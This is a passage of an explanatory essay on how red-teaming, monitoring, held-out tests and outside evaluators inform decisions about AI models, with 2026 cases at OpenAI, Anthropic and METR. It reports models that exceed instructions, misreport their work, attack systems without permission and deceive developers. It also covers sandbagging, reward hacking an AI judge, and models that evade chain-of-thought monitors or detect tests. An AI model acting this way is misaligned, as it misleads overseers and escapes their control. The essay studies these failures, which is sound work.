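*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes using debate to train a model on mathematics problems. A weaker model judged each solution eight times, and the share of favourable votes was the reward. In the debate version, the model also practised as a critic, whose reward was the share of unfavourable votes. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. A model trained with an answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. But the researchers had to limit the critic's length, and 150 words was the highest limit that worked. In early trials without a limit, the criticisms grew longer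 and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments.

### Attacks that lead to a repair or a refusal

A developer can use a successful red-team attack immediately. If the medicine chatbot gives good advice until a user says that her sister, a nurse, agrees with her, the developer can add similar conversations to the training data. The executive learns much less from a single attack. She would want to know how long the red team took to find it, how many other attacks would work, and how much damage they could do.

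Two red teams working separately could give the executive a rough idea of how many flaws remain. Suppose the first team finds 20 flaws and the second finds 15, with 10 in common. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which makes the total about 30. Together the teams know of 25, leaving about 5. If they had only 3 in common, the same calculation would give a total of about 100, leaving about 68. The developer would repair every known flaw in either case, but the executive might approve the launch with 5 unknown flaws and refuse it with 68. The real number left is probably higher, because the calculation assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, and some are harder to find than others.

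Test results can also lead a developer both to withhold a model and to try to fix it. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra (quoted at length in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). In internal tests, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning and use it for later models.

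Engineers need more detail than most decision-makers, and developers have reasons to keep that detail private. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, examined OpenAI's monitoring system in the summer of 2026. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, so a customer or regulator reading the summary would have to rely on OpenAI's claim.

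### Monitoring and containment

Monitoring and containment make a model safer to use without changing it. Monitoring means watching what the model does so that a person or another program can intervene. Containment limits what the model can reach, for example by cutting it off from the internet. Monitoring serves both aims, while containment is mostly direct safety work because it reduces harm whatever anyone decides about a launch.

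Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the monitoring system that OpenAI expanded in the summer of 2026. Classifiers inspect a model's internal activity and pass possible problems to automated investigators. Likely violations of critical security boundaries go to staff, who should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the system adds 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

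An automatic pause is part of the system, like a filter that blocks a bad answer. But if staff read the monitor's evidence and then end a training run or withdraw a model from internal use, the monitor has helped them decide about that model. The same alert can do both if the software pauses the work and a person then decides whether to resume it.

The number of alerts is poor evidence of how often a model misbehaves, though. Imagine a model that takes a million actions, 10 of them harmful, and a monitor that flags 90% of harmful actions and 0.1% of harmless ones. The monitor would flag 9 harmful actions and about 1,000 harmless ones. It could work well as a safeguard if someone can check the alerts quickly. But an executive who saw only the total number of alerts would think the model misbehaves about a hundred times as often as it does. If she saw only the confirmed cases, she would not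 learn about the harmful action the monitor missed.

Containment also limits what people can conclude from good behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company relies heavily on containment and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. Alignment becomes more important as the model gains wider access, and the company requires a safety review before each new stage. A model that did no harm while cut off from the internet may simply have had no opportunity to do any. Before giving it more access, the reviewers need evidence about the model itself as well as its containment.

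### AI systems as advisers

An AI system could also help people decide whether to trust other AI systems. Critch and Krueger use the term *AI-assisted deliberation* for a computer system's ability to help people think through information and reach decisions they endorse on reflection. Such a system might show the executive an argument about the chatbot she could not have found on her own. Critch and Krueger hoped such help would make people less likely to overlook a dangerous system. AI-assisted deliberation could also improve training, because raters who understand an answer better can give more accurate feedback.

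They compare the adviser to a busy executive's staff, who make difficult choices easier to evaluate but may also manipulate her, deliberately or by accident. In 2020 they had only indirect evidence that automated help could work, such as trials in which chatbots offering cognitive behavioural therapy reduced some symptoms of distress. The consultancy part of the experiment by Carro and colleagues is a closer test, and in it a single AI adviser did not improve people's judgement. The test was harsh because the adviser sometimes had to defend a false statement, whereas a company would presumably ask its adviser for the truth. But an adviser that was confidently wrong, or had a motive to mislead, might look much the same to the user as one told to defend a false statement.

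People may also find it hard to resist a persuasive adviser. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI systems with human persuaders in text conversations about UK policy (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, June 2026). The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters were paid to prepare and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a control group, they gave 21 pence more after talking to an AI and 7 pence more after talking to a professional canvasser.

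The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from the amount of information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up".

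When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. This is somewhat reassuring about lasting changes in public opinion, but much less so about decisions made soon after a conversation, such as an executive approving a launch the same afternoon.

This study shows that feeling convinced is a poor sign that an adviser is right. It isn't evidence that an adviser asked for a balanced view would mislead people, because the AI systems in it had instructions to persuade. An opposing adviser, as in debate, or a limit on length might help. Carro and colleagues told their debaters to keep each turn within 100 words, and Kenton and colleagues found that an AI judge needed some protection from long arguments too.

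### When a test becomes a training target

A developer with a good test for bad behaviour will be tempted to train the system to pass it. This may well make the system safer, but passing the test can then be weaker evidence of good behaviour than it was before.

Suppose a tool that detects deception from a model's internal activity catches 90% of deceptive models and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. A company applies it to 1,000 candidate models, 200 of which are deceptive. The company could reject every flagged model, or retrain each one until it passes. Suppose also that retraining removes the deception in half of the flagged deceptive models and only teaches the other half to avoid detection.

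| What the company does | Models available for release | Deceptive models among them |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses no test** | 1,000 | 200 (20%) |
| **Rejects every model that fails** | 780 | 20 (2.6%) |
| **Retrains until every model passes** | 1,000 | 110 (11%) |

Retraining improves safety by making 90 models honest. But a model that passes now has an 11% chance of being deceptive, compared with 2.6% when the company rejected models that failed. An executive who still assumes the 2.6% figure underestimates the risk by a factor of about four. And because every model eventually passes, the final result can no longer affect her choice, so its value of information is zero.

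The size of this loss depends on how often retraining teaches evasion. If it never did, only the 20 deceptive models that the tool had missed (2% of the total) would remain, and training against the test would be clearly worthwhile. But the company can't use the test to find out how often retraining teaches evasion.

Kenton and colleagues observed a similar loss in the version of their experiment without a critic. As training continued, the judge approved more solutions, but the share of correct ones fell. They could detect this decline only because they had an answer key that they did not use in training. They also used the Matthews correlation coefficient to measure how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The coefficient declined steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

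The problem also affects a model's written reasoning, or *chain of thought*. METR warned in its review of Anthropic's risk report that training could teach a model not to write about bad goals. This might happen if the program that assigns rewards read the reasoning and penalised any sign of cheating. OpenAI's training guidelines from September 29, 2026 therefore recommended that automated graders not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Graders should still penalise attempts to exploit the test environment.

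A developer that follows this practice gives up one possible way of improving the model in order to preserve a source of evidence about it. The practice only partly protects that evidence, because rewards for a model's answers and actions can still influence the reasoning that produces them. The developer therefore also has to check whether the reasoning remains informative. OpenAI uses the term *monitorability* for how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, and says it evaluates this during training and before deployment.

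### Tests that developers keep out of training

The usual remedy is a *held-out* test, which the developer doesn't use for training. The chatbot's developer might write 2,000 conversations about medicine, train the chatbot on half of them and test it on the rest. If the chatbot has merely memorised good answers to the first half, it will probably do worse on the second.

Testing a model on held-out questions does not help much if the model has learned to fool whoever marks the answers. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge's approval rose while accuracy fell on held-out problems as well, because what misled the judge on one problem also misled it on others. The gap between training and held-out rewards was smaller with the AI judge than with the answer key. A developer who took a small gap as a good sign would have preferred the AI judge, even though it was the less reliable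 source of rewards.

Sheshadri and colleagues had a similar result when they trained their models not to confess to hidden behaviours. The models also confessed far less often on 50 prompts that were not used in that training, even though they still had the behaviours. A held-out test that asked the models about their behaviour would have been misleading, but the auditing agent could still discover some of the behaviours by other means.

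A held-out test is therefore stronger if it uses a different kind of measurement as well as different questions. For instance, the chatbot's developer could train on ratings from an AI evaluator and save doctors' reviews for the final check. This costs more, and a model that detects that it is being tested might still behave well only during the test.

A held-out test also becomes less reliable if the developer uses it repeatedly to choose between models, even without training on it. Suppose the company makes 20 versions of the chatbot, all of which really give bad advice in 4 of every 1,000 conversations, and tries each version on 1,000 held-out conversations. There is about an 85% chance that at least one version will give bad advice no more than once. If the company picks that version, the chatbot will seem well within the limit of 2 per 1,000, although it is no better than the other 19.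 Testing it on fresh conversations would probably reveal the mistake. But if the company then used those conversations to keep searching the other versions for one that passed, it would soon need another fresh set.

People outside a company usually can't tell which tests influenced training or the choice of model. Apollo Research, another of the organisations working inside OpenAI, plans to examine part of this. thezvi reports that it will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether the reasoning behind any such attempt would be detectable. OpenAI has agreed to provide training data and records of training interventions along with the models and test results. Records like these could let a regulator give less weight to a test the company had trained against, while still relying on the others.

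## Who does each kind of work, and what incentives do they have?

METR, the nonprofit behind the time horizon, began inside an organisation that worked directly on safety. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had worked on safety and forecasting at OpenAI for three years when she decided to leave in the summer of 2022. According to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, she thought a neutral third party should develop AI evaluations. She had also been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees, and expected to advocate for safety more effectively from outside. That year she started ARC Evals within the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit led by Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the debate proposal. ARC Evals announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and on December 4 it became a separate nonprofit called METR.

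The split left each organisation with a fairly clear aim. The Alignment Research Center describes its mission as aligning future machine learning systems with human interests. It works on theory, currently formal explanations of how neural networks produce their behaviour. Its researchers reject a proposed method if they can think of any plausible way for it to fail, which lets them rule out most ideas without building anything. METR publishes its research so that "the public, governments, and companies can make informed decisions". It worries that people could lose control of AI because decision-makers don't see the danger coming, or because those who do see it fail to coordinate. But METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) also describes planned research on how well automated monitors work, which could help engineers improve a safeguard as well as help executives judge it.

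OpenAI divided its own work in a similar way. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to align AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. In October it announced a Preparedness team under Aleksander Madry to track, evaluate and forecast catastrophic risks from its models, and to help protect against them.

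Superalignment lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI moved Madry to other work that July. But it kept the Preparedness Framework, its rules for testing models against risk thresholds, and published a revised version in April 2025.

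Governments also set up testing bodies in the same period. The UK announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the international summit at Bletchley Park, to test advanced models, do basic safety research and share information. The United States announced an institute the same week, within its standards agency, NIST, and neither institute is a regulator. The UK institute also does direct safety work. Some of its staff worked on the protein filtering experiment, and in July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for alignment research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment groups, moved from technical research towards informing policymakers and the public.

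### Counting papers

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared what companies and universities publish. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. A keyword search for terms such as "safety", "evaluation" and "trust" cut the collection roughly in half. A language model then classified 1,178 of the remaining papers as research on safety and reliability.

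The model also put each of the 1,178 papers into one of eight categories, based on its title and abstract. Strauss and colleagues call the model o3-mini in some places and 4o-mini or o4-mini in others, so anyone repeating the classification would have to guess which one to use. They don't report how often the model's labels matched a person's.

Each institution received credit for a share of each paper equal to its share of the paper's authors, so joint papers were not counted twice. On this measure, safety and reliability made up 16% of company papers and 12% of university papers. The universities still published more of this research in total, the equivalent of 438 papers compared with the companies' 255.

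These figures don't show how much of the research informs decisions. The next table compares the eight categories with the two aims, as far as the definitions allow.

| Category | Closest aim | What the category mixes together |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment before deployment** | Direct safety work | Training methods and demonstrations of deception |
| **Testing and evaluation** | Informs decisions | Audits and work to make models more robust |
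| **Post-deployment risks and model traits** | Informs decisions | Studies of social effects and of traits that retraining could change |
| **Policy and governance** | Informs decisions | Evidence about AI systems and proposals for laws |
| **Interpretability and transparency** | Either | Explanations for engineers and for outsiders |
| **Privacy and security** | Either | Finding attacks and blocking them |
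| **Ethics and bias** | Either | Measuring bias and removing it |
| **Multi-agent and agentic safety** | Either | Studying failures and preventing them |

Four of the eight categories can't be assigned to one aim without re-examining the papers, and the other four fit only roughly. A total for each aim would therefore depend mostly on how someone divided the mixed categories. Strauss and colleagues find that company research concentrates on alignment, which is closest to direct safety work, and on testing and evaluation, which is closest to decision-informing work. Companies therefore don't do only direct safety work.

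The count probably misses a good deal of company research that helps people decide about AI. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, the documents in which developers publish test results for a new model. The sample also omits unpublished company research, and it includes papers from METR, Apollo Research or the government institutes only if someone at one of the eleven institutions was a co-author.

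### What the surveyed experts favoured

Surveys can show what researchers think is worth funding, which may differ from what they publish. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security. (This is not the O'Brien who led the *Deep Ignorance* experiment.) Only 53 replied, between December 2024 and March 2025, and they typically rated about five areas each. Of the 43 who described themselves, roughly half worked at universities, most of the rest worked in industry or nonprofits, and one worked for a government.

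Respondents scored each area from 1 to 5 on two questions. *Importance* was how far they agreed that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. *Tractability* was how far they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The researchers multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. The aims in the table are inferred from the descriptions of the areas. Where the two questions had different numbers of raters, the table gives the lower number.

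| Rank | Research area | Promise | Raters | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 21.25 | 3 | Informs decisions |
| **2** | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations | 20.22 | 3 | Informs decisions |
| **3** | Evaluating deception, scheming and persuasion | 20.19 | 4 | Informs decisions |
| **4** | Monitoring AI agents | 19.70 | 9 | Both |
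| **5** | Cyber evaluations | 19.13 | 4 | Informs decisions |
| **6** | Detecting and addressing hidden capabilities | 18.59 | 16 | Both |
| **7** | Measuring groups of interacting agents | 18.35 | 7 | Informs decisions |
| **8** | Security of multi-agent systems | 18.29 | 6 | Direct safety work |
| **9** | Quantifying cyber threats from advanced AI | 18.06 | 4 | Informs decisions |
| **10** | Managing conflicts between values | 18.00 | 4 | Direct safety work |

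Six of the top ten areas mainly inform decisions, and two more serve both aims. But the exact order means little. All three people who rated the importance of forecasting gave it 5, and if one had given it 4, its score would have dropped to 19.83 and it would have ranked third.

The questions may also have favoured evaluations. A small team can build a useful test with $10 million in two years, while securing a company's computers against theft may take much longer. "Access control and interface hardening", which is direct safety work, scored 4.75 for importance, as high as evaluating deception, but only 2.75 for tractability. On importance alone it would have been in the top four. The survey also left out policy research. Most of the people invited had written papers that the researchers used as examples of the areas, so many respondents may have been rating their own field, though nobody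 can check because the answers were anonymous.

An earlier set of interviews found more mixed preferences. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024. They were most excited about interpretability, governance research, and evaluations that need no access to a model's internals. McLean warns that his sample isn't necessarily representative either.

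### Money and staff in 2026

Evaluation groups have recently raised a lot more money. In November 2025 METR said it could make excellent use of about $15 million in 2026, or about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work. By August 2026 it had raised $71 million in six months, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). Epoch AI's *Support us* lists a $22.7 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026, compared with $8.5 million in April 2025. Epoch AI collects data on AI and forecasts its development, so nearly all of its work is decision-informing.

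METR had 20 employees when TIME profiled it in 2024, and now lists 25 technical staff, not counting operations, policy and leadership. But Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Barnes told Business Insider METR is struggling to hire enough researchers, even with the new money. The people METR needs, who understand how developers train and safeguard their models, could earn a great deal at the companies it assesses.

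These figures don't show whether decision-informing work now gets more money than direct safety work. Much direct safety work happens inside companies, which rarely say what it costs and may not separate it from the cost of building a product.

### Why developers might prefer direct safety work

If retraining stops the medicine chatbot from giving dangerous advice, the company has a better chatbot to sell. But if the measuring team finds that the advice is worse than expected, the company may have to delay the launch. That finding may be just as valuable to the public, but the company bears most of the cost.

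The paper counts offer some support for this. Strauss and colleagues searched all the generative AI papers, not just the safety ones, for keywords linked to particular risks. Companies published the equivalent of 24 papers on accuracy, such as false statements and coding errors, and universities published 28. On misinformation, companies published 8 and universities 53. Universities published more than twice as many papers overall, so accuracy made up about twice as large a share of company research as of university research, and misinformation about a third as large a share. Customers will pay for a more accurate model, while research on how a model might spread misinformation mostly creates bad publicity for the company that sells it.

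Anthropic defends RLHF as safety research even though the technique is profitable, and argues that more honest and controllable models can help with alignment research. It also says that alignment techniques don't have to be economically valuable, and that some may be inefficient or become useful only with more capable systems.

This last point suggests that the commercial incentive favours only some direct safety work. A fix for flattery improves the current product, while research on aligning systems that don't exist yet brings in no revenue for years. The end of Superalignment fits this, since the team was working on future systems and its leader complained about computing power and the priority given to products. But this is only one case, and OpenAI had other conflicts at the time.

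Developers also have reasons to produce evidence that informs decisions, especially evidence that supports a launch, because a good risk report can reassure customers and regulators. It is less clear whether they look equally hard for evidence against launching. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues note that a developer can benefit when a model *sandbags*, or performs below its real ability on a test, because a weaker result may help the developer meet regulatory standards. They see this as a structural reason companies might not invest enough in detecting hidden abilities, although they acknowledge that Anthropic and others do some of this work.

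Strauss and colleagues make the broader accusation that companies "severely neglect" the risks of systems already in use. Their evidence is that only 4% of company papers dealt with high-risk uses and topics such as medicine, finance, persuasion and copyright. But the figure for university papers was only 6%, and commercial incentives are a less obvious explanation for that. Universities also lack records of how people use the companies' products, which only the companies have. The keyword search is also crude. A paper counted as medical if its title or abstract mentioned hospitals or clinicians, and only 26% of the medical papers were also classified as safety research.

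Strauss and colleagues also report some evidence that public AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and cite reporting that the company may have held back papers for competitive reasons. Withholding papers could reduce publication of both kinds of work, but it is arguably worse for research meant to inform decisions, because regulators can't act on warnings they haven't seen, whereas a company can still make its own model safer with a training method it hasn't published.

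Anthropic said in 2023 that it would warn the public if AI safety proved unsolvable, which would mean arguing against its own business. It also wants to study the most advanced models, because some dangers may appear only in them, and building those models takes money that it mostly has to earn or raise from investors.

### Access to the models

An outside evaluator has less reason than a developer to want a good result, but it needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. One such evaluator, METR, said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had never meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. A bigger role for METR would depend partly on companies wanting one and giving it access, or on governments requiring them to.

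Giving outside evaluators access can also be a practical burden. Anthropic once said that working with METR had required significant science and engineering support. A commenter on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, who seemed to have first-hand knowledge, said Anthropic was rebuilding the software that ran its models, which made it difficult to keep a model available to outsiders. The commenter suggested a rule that companies might accept, giving at least one person at METR access to any model that at least ten people at the company could use.

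Anthropic went further on October 15, 2026. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may publish without approval, but Anthropic can ask them to redact material such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model design. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

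Other evaluators have less freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes three levels of access, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators at the middle level see less but can also publish without approval. At the lowest level, organisations such as SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results. Readers of a favourable review from this level can't tell whether Anthropic withheld permission for unfavourable ones.

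Anthropic compares the new arrangement to banking, where regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. But those inspectors work for a regulator with legal powers, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

Evaluators also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. It also said it was committed to bringing in outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, but employees may become more cautious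 either way. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Anthropic, by contrast, is encouraging its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues.

### Who pays the evaluators

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) argues that small evaluators can easily become financially dependent on the companies they assess. It cites Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and overlooked signs of fraud before the company collapsed. An evaluator might also own shares in a developer, or hope to work there later. Research on financial auditing has found that such incentives systematically bias results in favour of management.

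METR takes no money from AI companies, though several of them give it free use of their models for evaluations and research. Barnes once said in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR would accept donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR now refuses all donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

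Infobae reports that METR has been criticized for its closeness to the industry, and that some of its staff used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Several of its main funders have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on research into AI risk. Funders who worry about a catastrophe might be more interested in alarming results than reassuring ones, so refusing company money doesn't remove every possible bias. METR did agree with Anthropic that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low, which is some evidence against a bias towards alarming results.

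Public institutes avoid most of these problems because taxpayers fund them, but governments can change their priorities. In February 2025 the UK renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to test models and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The second task may make it awkward for the institute to publish evidence that would help a foreign regulator restrict an American model.

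## Has evidence about AI systems changed what developers and governments decided?

Evidence about AI systems seems to have changed several decisions that developers announced between May 2025 and November 2026. Usually the developer still released the model, but with stricter safeguards. OpenAI also cancelled one release and twice paused training. It is harder to find a government that restricted a model because of evidence about it.

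Evidence can come before a decision without causing it. The executive in charge of the medicine chatbot might get an unfavorable report and then postpone the launch because her servers aren't ready. To judge whether the report affected her decision, an outsider would want to know who had read it, what the company's rules required, and what else was happening at the time. The table lists six decisions with enough public information to attempt such a judgment.

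| Date | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| **May 2025** | Inconclusive tests of whether Claude Opus 4 could help someone make weapons | Anthropic released it with stricter safeguards |
| **July–August 2026** | OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks |
| **August–September 2026** | Tests of GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability | OpenAI released it but limited access to that ability |
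| **September 2026** | An agent in training reached the internet | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days |
| **September 2026** | Alignment tests of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI cancelled the release |
| **November 2026** | Mixed results for GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI released it with tighter limits on hacking |

### Acting on an inconclusive test

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. It announced this on May 22 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). The company's Responsible Scaling Policy ties safeguards to capability thresholds. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the policy requires the stricter level if a model has reached a threshold, or if the company hasn't yet established that the model is far enough below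 one.

The threshold in this case concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3 safeguards. It applied them to Opus 4 without having determined whether that model needed them, and said it might relax them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

Under a rule like this, uncertain evidence can change a decision. If the policy had required action only after someone showed that a model was dangerous, the same inconclusive tests would not have changed the decision.

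The safeguards themselves were direct safety work. Classifiers check prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow class of information about weapons. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights from theft. One of them limits how fast data can leave the company's secure computers, which makes the weights slow to steal because they are so large. At 10 megabytes per second, for example, copying a one-terabyte file would take more than a day.

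Anthropic might have used these safeguards whatever the results of the final tests. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing them because it expected a model to reach the threshold soon, so the tests of Opus 4 explain at most why it switched them on in May. The decision was also fairly cheap, because the company could still sell the model and expected the classifiers to add only moderately to the cost of running it.

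### The Critical designation of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework says a model reaches the Critical risk threshold for hacking if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws (*zero-days*) in many well-protected, important systems and turn them into working attacks. A model also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

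On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached this level. It had come to that conclusion the night before. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and said it would ask government agencies and some AI safety organisations to test the model.

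OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known flaws into attacks. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During this test, Astra also found and used two zero-days, which are flaws the software's developers don't yet know about.

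Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. These results come closer to what the threshold describes than a perfect benchmark score does, because the threshold concerns unknown flaws in protected systems.

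OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on September 1 and released it two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the first model to reach that level and the most capable the company had deployed broadly. OpenAI at first limited its use for advanced security work to a small group of testers, with more defenders to follow. It had also trained Astra to refuse more requests. In tests that tried to trick the model into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

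The designation probably explains the limits on advanced security work, since they restrict the ability found in the tests. It explains the other safeguards less well, because OpenAI had strengthened its protections against hacking with each launch since February, and in July its agents had broken into another company's systems. OpenAI warned that the safeguards could slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

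Under the framework, Astra needed stronger protection, but OpenAI had to judge for itself whether the safeguards were sufficient. It decided they were, and nobody outside the company had the power to overrule it.

### Two tests that disagreed about Astra

Some of the outside evidence about GPT-6 Astra was unfavourable, and OpenAI released the model anyway. OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because of a test the company based on the July break-in. The test gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the computers around them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

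The UK AI Security Institute got the opposite ranking. Before the public release, it tested Astra for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed such an attack without permission in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra sometimes invented identities to deceive software developers, and in some runs it continued after the institute had told it that anything not listed was off limits.

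Both results could be correct, because a model that has learned not to cheat on a hacking exercise may still break rules in a less familiar setting. The institute ran its tests in a simulation without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and it acknowledged that Astra's awareness of the simulation could have affected the results. OpenAI's test was also a simulation without active safeguards, so these conditions don't obviously explain the disagreement.

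OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated the day of the launch, has a section on the institute's alignment evaluation, so OpenAI had at least some of the institute's findings when it released the model. The company deployed Astra with monitors that automatically stop actions that look unauthorised, and these might catch behaviour of this kind. But OpenAI has publicly linked the monitors to the model's hacking ability and the July incident, so it isn't clear that the institute's findings changed anything about the release.

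### One release cancelled, the next approved

Three weeks later, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra and gave test results as its reason. This is probably the clearest public case of test results stopping a launch. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not name.

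Besides exceeding its instructions and misreporting its actions, the model used outside tools when that was unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. But it had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. The two findings may be related, since a model that keeps trying when a task gets hard may also bypass restrictions meant to stop it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the decision to pause the release as a trade-off and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", quoted by Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

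Unlike the Critical threshold, this standard has no public definition, and OpenAI didn't say how far short of it the model fell. Other explanations are also possible. OpenAI had spent the summer disclosing incidents in which its agents went where they shouldn't, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just backed calls for slower AI development. A model more likely to exceed its instructions would have been awkward to launch that month, even if its test results had been only slightly disappointing.

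On November 17 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. The company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and its rival Anthropic was days from its stock market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

The system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. In some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, and it showed more signs of detecting that it was being tested. thezvi argues that similar scores probably mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve.

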